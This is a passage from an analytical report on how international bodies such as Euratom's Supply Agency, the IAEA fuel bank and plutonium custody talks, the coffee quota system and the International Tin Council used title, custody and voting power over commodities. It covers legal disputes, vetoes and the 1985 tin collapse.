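Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU) mined uranium in Portugal. The country had no power reactors, so ENU had to export everything it produced. The French utility EDF took about 73 per cent of ENU's output under a long-term contract, but then decided against any further long-term contracts. Open-market prices were below ENU's production costs. In October 1987 ENU asked the Agency to exercise its option to buy, and its requests covered 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate.

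The Agency replied a year later that the problem was serious. In December 1989 the Commission supported a "special course of action" for cases like ENU's, and the Agency asked European utilities to take the uranium, but none agreed. In December 1990 ENU complained formally to the Commission, which acknowledged the complaint. In *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the Court treated the years of sympathetic replies as an implied refusal by the Agency. It ruled that the Commission had broken the Treaty by failing to decide on the complaint within a month.

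ENU had won the right to an answer, and the European Commission rejected its request in the *Commission Decision of 19 July 1993* (1993). The Commission said that the Treaty contained no "Community preference", so utilities could buy from whichever producers they chose, and that ENU's prices were too high to be competitive. The courts dismissed ENU's next case in 1995 and its appeal in 1997. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the Court of Justice held that the Treaty did not ban imports merely because European uranium was available at a price that was not excessive.

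In Hohfeld's terms, the Agency's option was a power to buy, but ENU needed the Agency to have a duty to buy. The refusal was lawful, but ENU waited almost six years for a final answer to a simple request. The delay was a small-scale case of paralysis, and ENU bore the cost as its unsold stock piled up.

### Limits on uranium from the former Soviet Union

After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states sold large amounts of cheap uranium to Europe. The Agency responded with a diversification policy. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 1999*, European users were to get no more than about a quarter of their natural uranium from those states and slightly less than a fifth of their enrichment from Russia. The Agency applied these limits case by case, in proportion to each user's purchases.

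The German nuclear operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE) challenged the policy. In November 1993 it submitted a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels at a low price, without stating where the uranium came from. When the Agency asked, the seller said it would come from the former Soviet republics, probably Russia. On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from there. The Agency's exclusive right covered sales within the Community as well as imports, so buying through a British company did not avoid the limit.

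KLE complained to the Commission that the Treaty did not mention diversification, that the Agency had never told users their quotas, and that the Agency was forcing KLE to pay excessive prices. The Commission answered in its *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) that there were no fixed quotas and that KLE's representatives had attended a meeting at which the Agency explained the policy. It also argued that unusually cheap Russian uranium would put KLE in a "privileged position", and so used a rule meant to give every user fair access as a reason to deny KLE the lower price.

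KLE lost in the Court of First Instance in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. The Agency kept its limits, although they were less strict than they sounded. Former Soviet states supplied 23 per cent of deliveries to EU utilities in 1992, 43 per cent in 1996 and 35 per cent in 1999. The 1999 deliveries were equivalent to 26 per cent of the fuel loaded into reactors that year, which is a fairer figure to compare with a limit based on needs.

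The signature also gave the Agency little information about where the uranium was. Between 1992 and 1999 companies brought 96,700 tonnes of uranium into the EU from the former Soviet states, including Western material re-enriched in Russia, but only 38,100 tonnes went to EU utilities. Traders and other intermediaries had imported most of the natural uranium. Because the Agency did not have custody, it had to carry out a special study to find the uranium that had not gone to utilities, which it traced to exports, storage and unsold stocks.

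### The signature and Russian fuel since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the EU a stronger reason to limit Russian supplies. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Euratom Supply Agency wrote that utilities had made significant progress in moving away from Russian supplies but that eliminating the rest was still a challenge. In May 2025 the Commission's REPowerEU roadmap, its plan for ending Russian energy imports, proposed restrictions on new Russian uranium and enriched uranium contracts that need the Agency's signature. It also planned trade measures against Russian enriched uranium. The bill that followed in June 2025 dealt with gas and oil and left nuclear fuel for later.

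The signature requirement is an attractive way to block new purchases because it can be used without unanimous agreement. The Agency can refuse a contract without asking the member governments, and the Commission can veto the Agency's approval. EU sanctions, by contrast, require unanimity, and Hungary, which runs Soviet-built reactors, said in 2023 that it would veto sanctions on nuclear energy.

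A refusal does not affect contracts that the Agency has already signed. A ten-year contract signed in 2021 would still have about five years left in 2026, although any amendment would need a new signature.

Article 75 leaves another gap, because a utility that sends its own uranium to Russia for enrichment and takes it back has to notify the Agency but does not need its signature. The Commission can stop such a deal only if it thinks the work would be inefficient or unsafe, or would lose material to the Community's detriment. In the Nuexco litigation, the Commission argued that all enrichment contracts should go through the Agency, but the Court decided that foreign producers' contracts with EU enrichment companies needed only notification, as Agence Europe reported in *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered by* (2006). A ban that relied on the Agency's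 signature alone would be easy to get around, but import restrictions could cover the returning fuel.

### Whether ownership mattered, and whether the Agency abused its power

The Agency's right to conclude contracts mattered more than the Community's title. The ENU and KLE disputes both concerned natural uranium, which the Community does not own, so abolishing Article 86 would have changed neither. If the Agency's signature had not been required, KLE could have bought its Russian uranium and the Community would have had no say.

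This evidence is biased, because courts hear about the powers that somebody uses. Title might matter more in an emergency that has never occurred, such as a government claiming all the fuel on its territory as national property. The Community could reply that it already owned the fuel, but it would still need someone to hand it over. The Council could also strengthen the title, because it can change the ownership rules by unanimous vote. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has both title to the fuel in its reserve and a say over who gets it.

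KLE's case comes closest to abuse. The Treaty's aim of regular supply gives the Agency a reasonable basis for avoiding dependence on one seller, and the courts let the policy stand, so it was within the mandate. The companies that paid for the policy had a harder time checking how the Agency applied it, because the limits were approximate and the Agency made exceptions. For example, it did not count some Soviet-origin uranium against a user's share if the user bought it together with European uranium. This exception rewarded companies for buying European uranium, although the Commission had told ENU that there was no Community preference.

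The first appeal also went to the Commission, which supervises the Agency and had an interest in defending its policy. KLE could go to an independent court, but it waited five years for a final judgment. On balance, this was lawful trade policy with too little transparency. A complete refusal of Russian fuel would be harder to defend if a utility had no other supplier for its reactors, because the Agency's main task is to ensure that every user gets fuel.

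## Physical custody in plutonium stores and the IAEA fuel bank

Euratom owns nuclear fuel that others hold, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also dates from 1957, has the right to hold nuclear material itself. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, the IAEA can store uranium and plutonium that governments supply and, in some cases, require them to hand over plutonium they do not yet need.

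The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and, like Euratom, runs safeguards to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its inspectors have counted plutonium for decades, but governments have never let the agency set up a plutonium store. The agency owns a reserve of reactor fuel, but a Kazakh company runs the factory in Kazakhstan where the fuel is stored.

### Custody in the Statute

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would collect uranium and fissile material from national stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful use. Governments approved the Statute of that agency, the IAEA, three years later. Under Article IX, a member may offer the agency special fissile material on terms they agree. The member can keep the material in its own storage or, with the agency's consent, move it to an IAEA depot. A member that keeps the material must deliver it "without delay" to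 whichever country the agency names, so the IAEA could allocate fuel without having custody of it. The 35-member Board of Governors decides how countries may use the material, normally by simple majority.

The agency must protect the material it stores against weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and its staff under the Statute includes guards. It must also avoid concentrating large amounts of material in any one country or region. This requirement is a milder version of the strategic balance in the 1946 plan.

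A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can then separate from the spent fuel. Where a country's arrangement with the IAEA includes safeguards, Article XII.A.5 allows the agency to require the country to deposit any separated plutonium beyond what it needs for research and for reactors that exist or are under construction. The country can ask for the deposit back for the same permitted uses, and the IAEA must return it promptly.

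In Hohfeld's terms, the IAEA has a power to require countries to deposit surplus plutonium and a duty to return it. But the article does not specify who judges whether a country has a permitted use in mind. If the country's word is enough, the IAEA must return the plutonium, just as Hohfeld's innkeeper must accept a traveller. If the IAEA judges, it can refuse to return a country's own plutonium.

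Governments left these powers almost entirely unused. Fischer, who helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then worked at the agency for over two decades, writes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that the political climate had changed so much by 1958 that the agency could not begin some of the main tasks in its Statute. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, found that nobody had ever acted on the agency's custody rights.

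### The plutonium storage talks of 1978 to 1982

Interest in the deposit rule revived after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Safeguards require careful accounts of plutonium but do not limit how much a country may accumulate, and a country with a large stock could make a bomb quickly. An internal study, which the IAEA's *International Plutonium Management* summarised in 1977, suggested that it might be time to activate Article XII.A.5. The study called for one set of rules for every country on the release of plutonium, both for domestic use and for export. It also expressed doubt that the IAEA would pay for a store from its own budget.

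The IAEA's Director General convened an expert group in December 1978, and most countries with advanced nuclear programmes took part. The group started from the idea that all separated plutonium beyond current needs would go under international control and be released under agreed rules. According to Berkhout, they could not agree on what counted as excess, the conditions for release, or where to put the stores.

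The definition of excess determines how much plutonium the scheme covers. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019), a much later Japanese proposal, sets out four possible definitions. Suppose a country has 10 tonnes of plutonium, plans to use 2 tonnes a year and needs 1 tonne as a working stock.

| Definition of excess | Amount the country deposits |
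|---|---|
| Everything above a reasonable working stock | 9 tonnes |
| Everything without a planned use in the next three years | 4 tonnes |
| Whatever the holder chooses to declare | Possibly nothing |
| The whole stock | 10 tonnes |

The expert group worked for three years on a single scheme, later called Alternative A. In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive one, which became Alternative B. Three other countries responded with a scheme stricter than Alternative A. The expert group finished its work in October 1982, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1982* (1983). *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) recounts that the group sent all three schemes to the Board of Governors without recommending any.

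Berkhout describes the strictest and loosest options. Under the strictest, the IAEA would control all plutonium stocks continuously. A government that wanted some back would submit a "statement of use" showing a legitimate peaceful purpose, which the IAEA could assess before releasing anything. Under the loosest, governments would register excess plutonium voluntarily and get it back immediately on request. The strictest option is presumably the three countries' scheme and the loosest Alternative B, with Alternative A somewhere in between.

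Suppose a government has one tonne in the store and asks for 200 kilograms, which is 25 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity for a country seeking its first bomb. Under the voluntary option, the government can withdraw the plutonium on its own authority. The IAEA would learn of the withdrawal but could not prevent it. Under the strict option, the IAEA can veto the withdrawal, and the plutonium stays in the store by default until the agency is satisfied. If the Board decided by simple majority, a country's access to its own fuel would depend on the votes of other governments, much as the Soviet Union had feared in 1946.

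The main debate was over whether the IAEA could withhold plutonium that a country had registered. A store that returned everything on demand would add little to safeguards, since a government could take its plutonium out just before it started on a bomb, though an unusually large request would give some warning. But governments with reactors to run had reason to worry that the agency would hold back fuel they had paid for.

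American policy probably increased that worry. A 1978 US law imposed new conditions on nuclear exports, and the United States could already stop most customers from reprocessing the fuel it had supplied. Fischer reports that several countries saw the law as an arbitrary change to agreed contracts. A plutonium store with a veto would have added another authority whose permission they needed.

Only a few national positions are clear. Britain took a full part in the talks, and its energy minister, John Moore, told Parliament in March 1982 that the proposals would extend existing safeguards. He did not expect Britain to store plutonium from reprocessing abroad (Hansard 1982). Archelaus Turrentine of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that some participants had broken ranks. He wanted to keep the idea alive by making it attractive to the countries that held plutonium (Turrentine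 1983, *International Plutonium Storage*).

Countries that already had custody of their plutonium had the strongest position in the talks, because it stayed where it was if they did nothing. Shea (1993), in *On the Application of IAEA Safeguards to Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium*, attributes the failure particularly to the location of stores and the terms of withdrawal. A store beside a national reprocessing plant would leave the plutonium within reach of the government that the scheme was supposed to restrain, while a store abroad would make the plutonium's owner depend on a foreign host.

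No international plutonium store was set up. In 1997 nine countries, including the main holders of plutonium, agreed to voluntary guidelines under which they publish their stocks each year. Publishing the figures makes the stocks easier to see but does not limit them. Berkhout put the world's surplus of separated civil plutonium at about 150 tonnes in 1997. By the end of 2016 civil stocks were about 290 tonnes, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

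### Custody on paper for Japan's plutonium

Japan had 47 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, and its neighbours worried about how Japan might use it. In a 2014 Arms Control Today article, *IAEA Custody of Japanese Plutonium Stocks*, Fred McGoldrick proposed a narrower use of Article XII.A.5, which had still never been put into effect. Japan would place its excess plutonium in IAEA custody without moving it. Japan would keep title, Japanese companies would run the stores, and Japanese authorities would guard them.

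To take plutonium out, Japan would give the IAEA a certificate stating the amount, destination, use and timetable. Release would be routine, without debate by the Board. The agency would only check the certificate against agreed conditions, and this limit on its discretion might have satisfied some of the countries that objected in 1982. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's later version would allow more judgement, since experts chosen by Japan and the IAEA could assess whether the plan was reasonable.

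McGoldrick called this arrangement custody, but Japan would keep physical possession of the plutonium and the IAEA would gain a conditional veto over its removal. He suggested that a two-key system could back up the veto, so that the store would open only if an IAEA official and a Japanese official both acted. The operator would still need a way in if there was a fire.

The main benefit of IAEA custody would be the clear warning that the consultants of 1946 had wanted from a ban on national uranium mines. A government that moves its own plutonium under ordinary safeguards may be doing nothing wrong, but removing it from IAEA custody without permission would be open defiance, though somebody would still have to respond.

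### The fuel bank at Ulba

The IAEA's fuel bank holds low-enriched uranium, the fuel most power reactors use. Nobody can make it into a bomb without enriching it further. The bank exists for countries whose normal supply is interrupted. Its supporters also hope that a dependable reserve will give governments less reason to build enrichment plants, which can produce bomb material as well as fuel.

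The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, pledged $50 million for the bank in 2006 on condition that others gave $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan provided the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015). Some early fuel bank proposals would have served only countries that gave up enrichment, and many developing countries objected. The IAEA does not impose that condition. A country that the IAEA turns down may still buy fuel from any willing seller.

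The Board authorised the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following year. The uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank can hold 90 tonnes in 60 cylinders, enough to run a large 1,000-megawatt reactor, which could power a big city for three years. In June 2015 the IAEA announced that the donations of about $150 million would cover the purchase and at least ten years of operation.

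The host-state agreement, which appears in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), gives the IAEA legal ownership and control of the uranium. Kazakhstan must provide a licensed operator, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, and is responsible for safety and guarding. Kazakhstan also pays most of the storage costs, while the IAEA contributes one euro a year.

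Custody therefore belongs to the Kazakh side, but the IAEA can lock and seal its property and install monitoring equipment. Its staff have a right to enter at any time, though Kazakhstan may escort them. The operator, Kazakh regulators and emergency crews don't need the Director General's consent to reach the uranium when their jobs require it, but the operator must record and report each visit.

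### How the IAEA releases fuel

A country can buy from the bank only if it cannot get low-enriched uranium on the commercial market, from another government or by any other means. It must also comply with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. This rules out India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never accepted such safeguards. The Board set the criteria in advance and left the Director General to apply them, so the Board does not have to vote on each request.

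These criteria leave some discretion. A country may say that nobody will sell to it when suppliers have merely asked for more than it wants to pay. The Board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. If all 35 members vote, 18 can make that finding, and no member can block it alone.

Once the IAEA approves a sale, it must send Kazakhstan a list of the intended exports, in Russian and with six-digit customs codes, at least 90 days before export, and give the route and border crossing at least 30 days before. The uranium therefore cannot leave for about three months, even if everybody cooperates. It must then cross another country, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. When the IAEA signed the host-state agreement in August 2015, it noted that it had signed a transit agreement with Russia that June. It signed a second with China in 2017.

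### If Kazakhstan refuses to let the fuel leave

Suppose the IAEA approves a sale and sends its list on 1 January, and Kazakhstan stops the first cylinders when they are due to leave on 1 April. The agreement does not give Kazakhstan a general veto. It exempts the uranium from export bans and forbids Kazakhstan to obstruct its movement. But the government could still cause a delay without announcing a seizure, by saying that the shipment did not meet safety standards or that the list was incomplete. The two sides would have to argue about that first.

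If talks failed, the dispute would go to three arbitrators. The IAEA could appoint one immediately, but Kazakhstan could take six months to appoint the second. Those two arbitrators would then have six months to agree on a chair, after which the President of the International Court of Justice could choose one. Fifteen months after the sale, the panel might not have held its first hearing. The buyer's reactor could be idle by then, because power reactors usually need new fuel every one to two years.

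| | Who has it | On the day of the refusal | After an award for the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | IAEA | The IAEA can sell the uranium but cannot deliver it | Kazakhstan has no claim to keep it |
| Immunity | IAEA | Kazakh courts, officials and legislators cannot lawfully take it | The same protection continues |
| Physical possession | Kazakh operator and guards | They can keep the cylinders where they are | They still have to hand them over |

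The IAEA's title to the uranium has some value. Kazakhstan could not lawfully sell the uranium to somebody else, and the IAEA would not have to prove that it had only lent or deposited the material. Immunity prevents Kazakhstan from changing this through legislation or its own courts. This protection would be most useful if the Ulba plant went bankrupt, because creditors could not seize the cylinders along with the plant's other property. The owners of the uranium in the Nuexco dispute had no such protection.

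Neither of these legal positions gives the IAEA the physical means to remove the uranium. The IAEA has no force that could enter the plant, and it cannot disable the uranium remotely, as an owner of AI chips held in a third country might be able to do with the chips. It could end the agreement for a serious breach, but only after a year's notice. If Kazakhstan was at fault, it would have to pay for moving the bank abroad, but the move would still require Kazakhstan to release the uranium.

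Kazakhstan has little reason of its own to refuse to release fuel from the IAEA bank. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and keeping one reactor's worth of fuel would not justify alarming its customers. A refusal would be more likely if a powerful neighbour wanted the buyer to go without. A host that seized stored plutonium, by contrast, could start work on a bomb while the arbitrators were still being chosen.

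### If a transit country refuses

Kazakhstan's promises do not bind Russia. If Russia closed its route before the uranium left, the IAEA could try to send it through China, but the change would require another 30 days' notice and new transport arrangements. With two agreed routes, Russia and China could block a release only if both refused transit, while Kazakhstan could block one alone.

The IAEA would be worse off if Russia stopped a train already on Russian territory, because Russia would then have the cylinders and the Kazakh operator could do nothing to help. The Statute entitles the IAEA to the immunities it needs in every member country, including Russia. Members can take disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice, but the IAEA cannot sue there itself. It could ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly allowed it, but the opinion would not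 release the train.

The buyer could look for fuel elsewhere. Russia keeps a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, Britain guarantees the supply of enrichment services, and the United States has its own reserve. Angarsk would be little use to a country that Russia was trying to cut off. The British and American arrangements avoid the transit problem, but only a buyer on good enough terms with one of those governments could use them, and such a buyer would probably not have come to the bank.

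## Allocation authority in coffee quotas and the tin buffer stock

Governments have also created international bodies to steady the prices of ordinary commodities. The International Coffee Organization limited how much coffee each exporting country could sell, but it never owned or stored any. The International Tin Council also limited exports, but it owned a **buffer stock** of tin, which it bought when prices were low and meant to sell when they were high. In both bodies exporters and importers voted separately, and a single large country could block a decision. The coffee quotas lapsed in 1989 when members stopped agreeing, and countries could then export as much as they liked. After the tin members stopped agreeing, the Council's manager kept supporting the price with borrowed money until the Council owed about £900 million.

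### How coffee quotas worked

In the early 1960s the world grew about 30 per cent more coffee than it drank, and prices were at a 14-year low. Six Latin American countries earned more than half their export income from coffee. In 1962 exporting and importing governments signed the International Coffee Agreement, which introduced quotas the following year.

The Organization's governing council estimated demand each year and set a total for exports. The treaty had already fixed each country's share of that total, at least until 1965. If the total was 46 million bags, for example, a country with a 10 percent share could export 4.6 million.

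The Organization had no custody of coffee, so it relied on customs officers in the importing countries. The US Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) recommended a bill that would let the president turn away members' coffee if it arrived without a certificate of origin, and limit imports from countries outside the agreement. The United States drank half the world's coffee, and few exporters could do without that market, so American customs helped enforce the quotas by excluding coffee from it. The quotas covered only sales to importing members, as Coggins explains, so exporters could still sell surplus coffee to non-members.

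### Why Brazil or the United States could block alone

Exporters had 1,000 votes in total, and so did importers. Almost every important decision needed two-thirds of the votes on each side, or 667 if everybody voted. Brazil had 346 of the exporters' votes in 1962, which left the other exporters with 654, 13 too few to pass a decision without it. The United States had 400 of the importers' votes, which left the other importers with 600, also too few.

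Neither country could pass a decision alone. The smallest group of importers that could reach two-thirds was the United States, West Germany, France and Sweden. Without the United States, it took at least five importers to block a decision, for example West Germany, France, Sweden, Canada and the Netherlands.

The effect of blocking a vote depended on whether the council had already set the annual quota. If the council could not agree on one, exports were unlimited, so the United States could prevent any limit by voting no. Once set, a quota stayed in force until exporters and importers both agreed to change it, so Brazil could keep supplies tight for the rest of the year by refusing an increase. The Senate committee still expected exporters to behave reasonably, because importers could retaliate when the next annual quota came up for a vote.

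The first test of this arrangement came in the summer of 1963, when frost and drought cut Brazil's crop to a quarter of its normal size. The council set the quota at 45.7 million bags in August, and in November a proposal to raise it by 2.25 per cent failed by 25 votes. In February 1964 the council approved a 5 per cent increase, and by June further changes had brought the total to 48.8 million bags.

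American shoppers paid about 70 cents a pound for coffee in December 1963 and nearly 85 cents 13 months later. Five senators who opposed the bill calculated that this was costing Americans $487 million a year. They also thought that exporters had released more coffee only because Congress was threatening to reject the bill. The committee's majority replied that prices had risen much further after a frost in 1954, when there was no agreement. In their calculation, the five senators blamed the agreement for a price rise that the lost harvest would have caused anyway. But they were right that the United States could not get more coffee during a shortage without the consent of countries that profited from it.

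### Who gained from the quotas

Exporting countries gained as a group, mostly at the expense of coffee drinkers. *Market Power in International Commodity Trade* (Igami 2015) treats the coffee agreement as a cartel treaty, and *The International Coffee Agreement* (Arnold 1987) calls it a successful attempt to form a cartel. The American government accepted higher prices partly for political reasons. The Senate committee presented the bill as support for the Alliance for Progress, President Kennedy's aid programme for Latin America. The American coffee industry also backed the bill.

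The exporters then had to divide the gains. Suppose the quotas hold the price at $1.20 a pound and a country can grow coffee for 80 cents. Every extra 60-kilogram bag in its quota is worth about $53 to it, so 100,000 extra bags are worth $5.3 million a year. The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Donald Lien studied this bargaining, and their *Political Power in the International Coffee Organization* describes it as politics taking the place of the market.

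They considered whether the Shapley value, a measure of power from game theory, could explain who got what. If members join a coalition one at a time, a member's Shapley value is the share of all possible joining orders in which its votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one. If three exporters have 50, 30 and 20 votes and a decision needs 67, the largest is decisive in four of the six possible orders and the other two in one each. The exporter with 30 votes therefore has no more power than the one with 20.

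*A Note on the International Coffee Agreement* (Bates and Lien, 1984) modelled the quotas for 1982 as a voting game and tested whether the model could distinguish the proposals that passed from those that failed. In such a game, a country's quota depends on how badly others need its votes, and a high-cost grower can do better than a low-cost one.

Politically set quotas were slow to follow changes in taste. Drinkers in the 1980s wanted more of the smoother arabica coffees, but the countries that grew them were also bound by quotas. The quotas lapsed in July 1989 after members failed to renew them. According to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*, the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos declared that month that the agreement had failed because it could not adapt to the market.

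Prices fell sharply and in 1992 reached their lowest level in 20 years, according to *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability* (Foli, 2015). Exporters asked for quotas again, but importers preferred free trade. The fall suggests that the quotas had been keeping prices up, but it probably exaggerates their effect, because years of high prices had encouraged farmers to plant more coffee than the market could absorb. The Organization survived without its allocation authority, and it had no stock to sell or loans to repay.

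### How the Tin Council bought, stored and pledged metal

Six successive tin agreements ran from 1956 to 1989. The sixth, which came into force in July 1982, had 23 countries and the European Economic Community as members. The United States, the Soviet Union and Bolivia stayed out, as did Brazil, whose tin mining was growing quickly.

The Council set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. If the price reached the ceiling, the Council's buffer stock manager sold tin. If it fell to the floor, he had to offer to buy tin until the price recovered or the money ran out, unless the Council told him otherwise. Lord Oliver quotes this rule in the House of Lords case *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). The agreement provided for a buffer stock of 50,000 tonnes, with 30,000 financed by governments and the rest by loans. Members' initial contributions were equivalent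 to 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne (Hansard, 1985), which is about £139 million.

The Tin Council had title to the tin, which was in the custody of warehouses. The warehouses issued warrants, documents that entitled the bearer to a particular lot of metal, and the buffer stock manager could pledge these to banks as security for loans. The Council could therefore use its title to borrow money, which Euratom has never done with its title to nuclear fuel.

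Suppose the manager started with 1,000 tonnes of tin worth £10 million. The banks wanted security worth 125 per cent of what they lent, so he could pledge the tin for £8 million and buy another 800 tonnes. He could then pledge those for £6.4 million, and so on. If he went as far as the banks allowed, he would control 5,000 tonnes worth £50 million and owe £40 million. If the price then fell by a tenth, the banks would demand another £5 million of security. If it fell by a fifth, the tin would be worth only as much as he owed.

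The manager also traded tin for future delivery on the London Metal Exchange, the main market for such contracts. He could sell metal to a broker and agree to buy it back later, which raised cash without releasing tin to users. He could also contract to buy tin months ahead. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, compares the result to a pyramid scheme. Forward purchases pushed the price up, which made the Council's existing tin look more valuable and so supported further purchases.

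### Export controls and the countries outside them

The agreement's founders had expected export controls to close most of the gap between supply and demand, and the buffer stock to deal with the rest. The Council imposed strict controls in April 1982, and its producing members cut their exports by almost 40 per cent for three years.

Other producers filled much of the gap. Brazil's exports rose by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, and smugglers in South-East Asia moved about the same amount. Between 1980 and 1984, the Council members' share of world tin production fell from 74 to 52 per cent. American customs officers helped enforce the coffee quotas, but the largest tin importers were outside the tin agreement and had no duty to turn away Brazilian or smuggled metal.

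The manager therefore had to buy the tin that the export controls failed to keep off the market. He bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982 and about 9,000 more over the next two years.

The exchange rate made the floor price increasingly expensive to defend. The Council set the floor in Malaysian ringgit, which was linked to the dollar, but did most of its buying and borrowing in pounds. As the dollar rose against the pound, the same floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985.

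### A floor that members would not lower

Tin producers and consumers also had 1,000 votes each, and major changes needed two-thirds of the votes on each side. Canada and some other consumers wanted a lower floor price. Malaysia strongly opposed a reduction and, as Mallory points out, had enough of the producers' votes to prevent any change.

| Decision | Who could block it alone | What happened if members did not agree |
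|---|---|---|
| Annual coffee quota | Brazil or the United States | No limit on exports |
| Larger coffee quota during the year | Brazil or the United States | The existing quota continued |
| Lower floor price for tin | Malaysia | The manager kept supporting the old floor while he had funds |

The coffee and tin bodies had almost the same voting rule, but deadlock over the annual coffee quota stopped the Coffee Organization from intervening in the market, while deadlock over the tin floor price committed the Tin Council to spending more. Malaysia's position made sense for Malaysia because its mines received the higher price for every tonne they sold, while most of the cost fell on other members and, increasingly, on the Council's lenders.

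In March 1985 the Council compromised by letting the buffer stock manager trade below the floor price without lowering the floor itself. The pound then rose against the dollar, so the tin the banks held as security lost value in pounds. The banks asked for more tin, and the manager could not find all of it.

### The collapse of 24 October 1985

In September the manager urged governments to put in more money and stop "gambling on its good fortune". Tin-producing countries agreed to prepare a £60 million contribution, and one of them promised an early payment but never made it. The banks froze the Council's credit. On the morning of 24 October, the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he had run out of funds, and the exchange suspended trading in tin.

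London's financial firms obtained a confidential audit of the Council's position that December, and Mallory gives its main figures.

| Position on 24 October 1985 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tin in the Council's own name | 52,540 tonnes |
| Tin it controlled in the names of banks and brokers | 26,845 tonnes |
| Tin it had agreed to buy later | 63,504 tonnes |
| Gross debts | £897 million |

The buffer stock manager controlled about 79,000 tonnes of tin, although the agreement provided for a stock of 50,000. According to the auditors' figures, 120,819 tonnes remained to be valued and probably sold after allowing for contracts with a settled price. This was about eight months of world consumption. The Council owed a third of its debts to 16 banks and other financial institutions, and the rest to metal brokers.

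Within weeks the price on smaller markets had fallen by a third, to about £6,000 a tonne. When offered help, the Council mostly adjourned its meetings. The creditors eventually proposed a new company that would take over the tin and sell it over three years. Governments would put in £200 million and the creditors £70 million. Most members gave conditional support, but Indonesia and Thailand refused on 6 March 1986. The exchange then made its members settle their outstanding contracts at £6,250 a tonne, and the market price soon fell below £4,000. That year Malaysia closed 30 per cent of its tin mines and Thailand 40 per cent.

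### What the members knew

Paul Channon, the British trade secretary, told the Commons in July 1986 that the manager had contracted to sell 60,000 tonnes of tin in the future without fixing the price. He said members did not learn this until after the collapse, according to Hansard. Each £1,000 fall in the price per tonne would reduce the Council's receipts for that tin by £60 million.

Members normally saw edited quarterly reports that were months out of date. The treaty let the Council ask its executive chairman for information about the buffer stock at any time, but only the Council as a whole had this right. Britain, which had between 4 and 5 per cent of the votes, and the European Community tried to get better reports in 1983, but other members would not agree. Secrecy was defensible because anyone who knew the buffer stock manager's plans could have made money by trading ahead of him.

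Channon also said that the available information had not suggested an impending collapse, and that the Council's debts had even fallen between 1983 and mid-1985. This is less convincing, because although ministers may well not have known how large the forward sales were, they had good reason to doubt that the Council could pay its bills. In February 1984 a Bank of England official warned the exchange not to assume that governments would step in if the manager ran out of money. Lord Williams told the Lords that one broker had stopped dealing with the Council about 18 months before the collapse (Hansard (1985)). In May 1985 the Council's own executive chairman warned members in writing that insolvency was possible and that they would have to cover the remaining debts.

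### Why members did not have to pay

The creditors could win arbitration awards against the Council but could not collect much, because it had already pledged almost all its remaining assets. They therefore sued its members. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the creditors on 26 October 1989. They had made three main arguments.

The first argument was that the International Tin Council was only a name under which the governments traded together. The judges disagreed, because a British order of 1972 gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", so it signed contracts as a separate legal person.

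The creditors also argued that members were liable for the Council's debts even if it was a separate legal person, as partners are in some kinds of firm. Lord Templeman answered that in English law only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the governments had signed none of these contracts. The creditors had also not shown that international law made states liable for the debts of an organisation they belonged to. Even if such a rule had existed, British courts could not have enforced it, because Parliament had never made the tin treaty part of British law.

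The creditors' last argument was that the International Tin Council had acted as the governments' agent. This also failed, because the 1972 order let the Council make contracts in its own right.

The treaty was little help to the creditors because it set out how to share what remained after the sale of the buffer stock, but made no provision for the stock being worth less than its debts. It did provide for government guarantees of loans where necessary, so a cautious bank could have asked for one. Lord Templeman observed that traders had long known the danger of dealing with a corporation without security or a guarantee from its members.

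Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but said the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He thought governments should pay in proportion to their contributions to the buffer stock, but that they could be made to do so only through diplomacy. In December 1989 the members settled for £182.5 million, about 40 per cent of what the creditors claimed, without admitting liability. Members of the rubber agreement, another scheme with a buffer stock, wrote a limit on their liability into their treaty.

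In Hohfeld's terms, the creditors had rights against the Council, but the governments that controlled it had no duty to pay that an English court could enforce. A government could therefore vote for a high floor price, or block a lower one, without bearing the full losses if the policy failed.

### Mismanagement and its rivals

British ministers blamed the crisis on over-production. The world used only slightly more tin in 1988 than in 1979, while Brazil's annual mine output rose from under 7,000 tonnes to 44,000. In 1981 consumption fell to 85 per cent of production, and no manager could have supported a high price indefinitely against such over-production.

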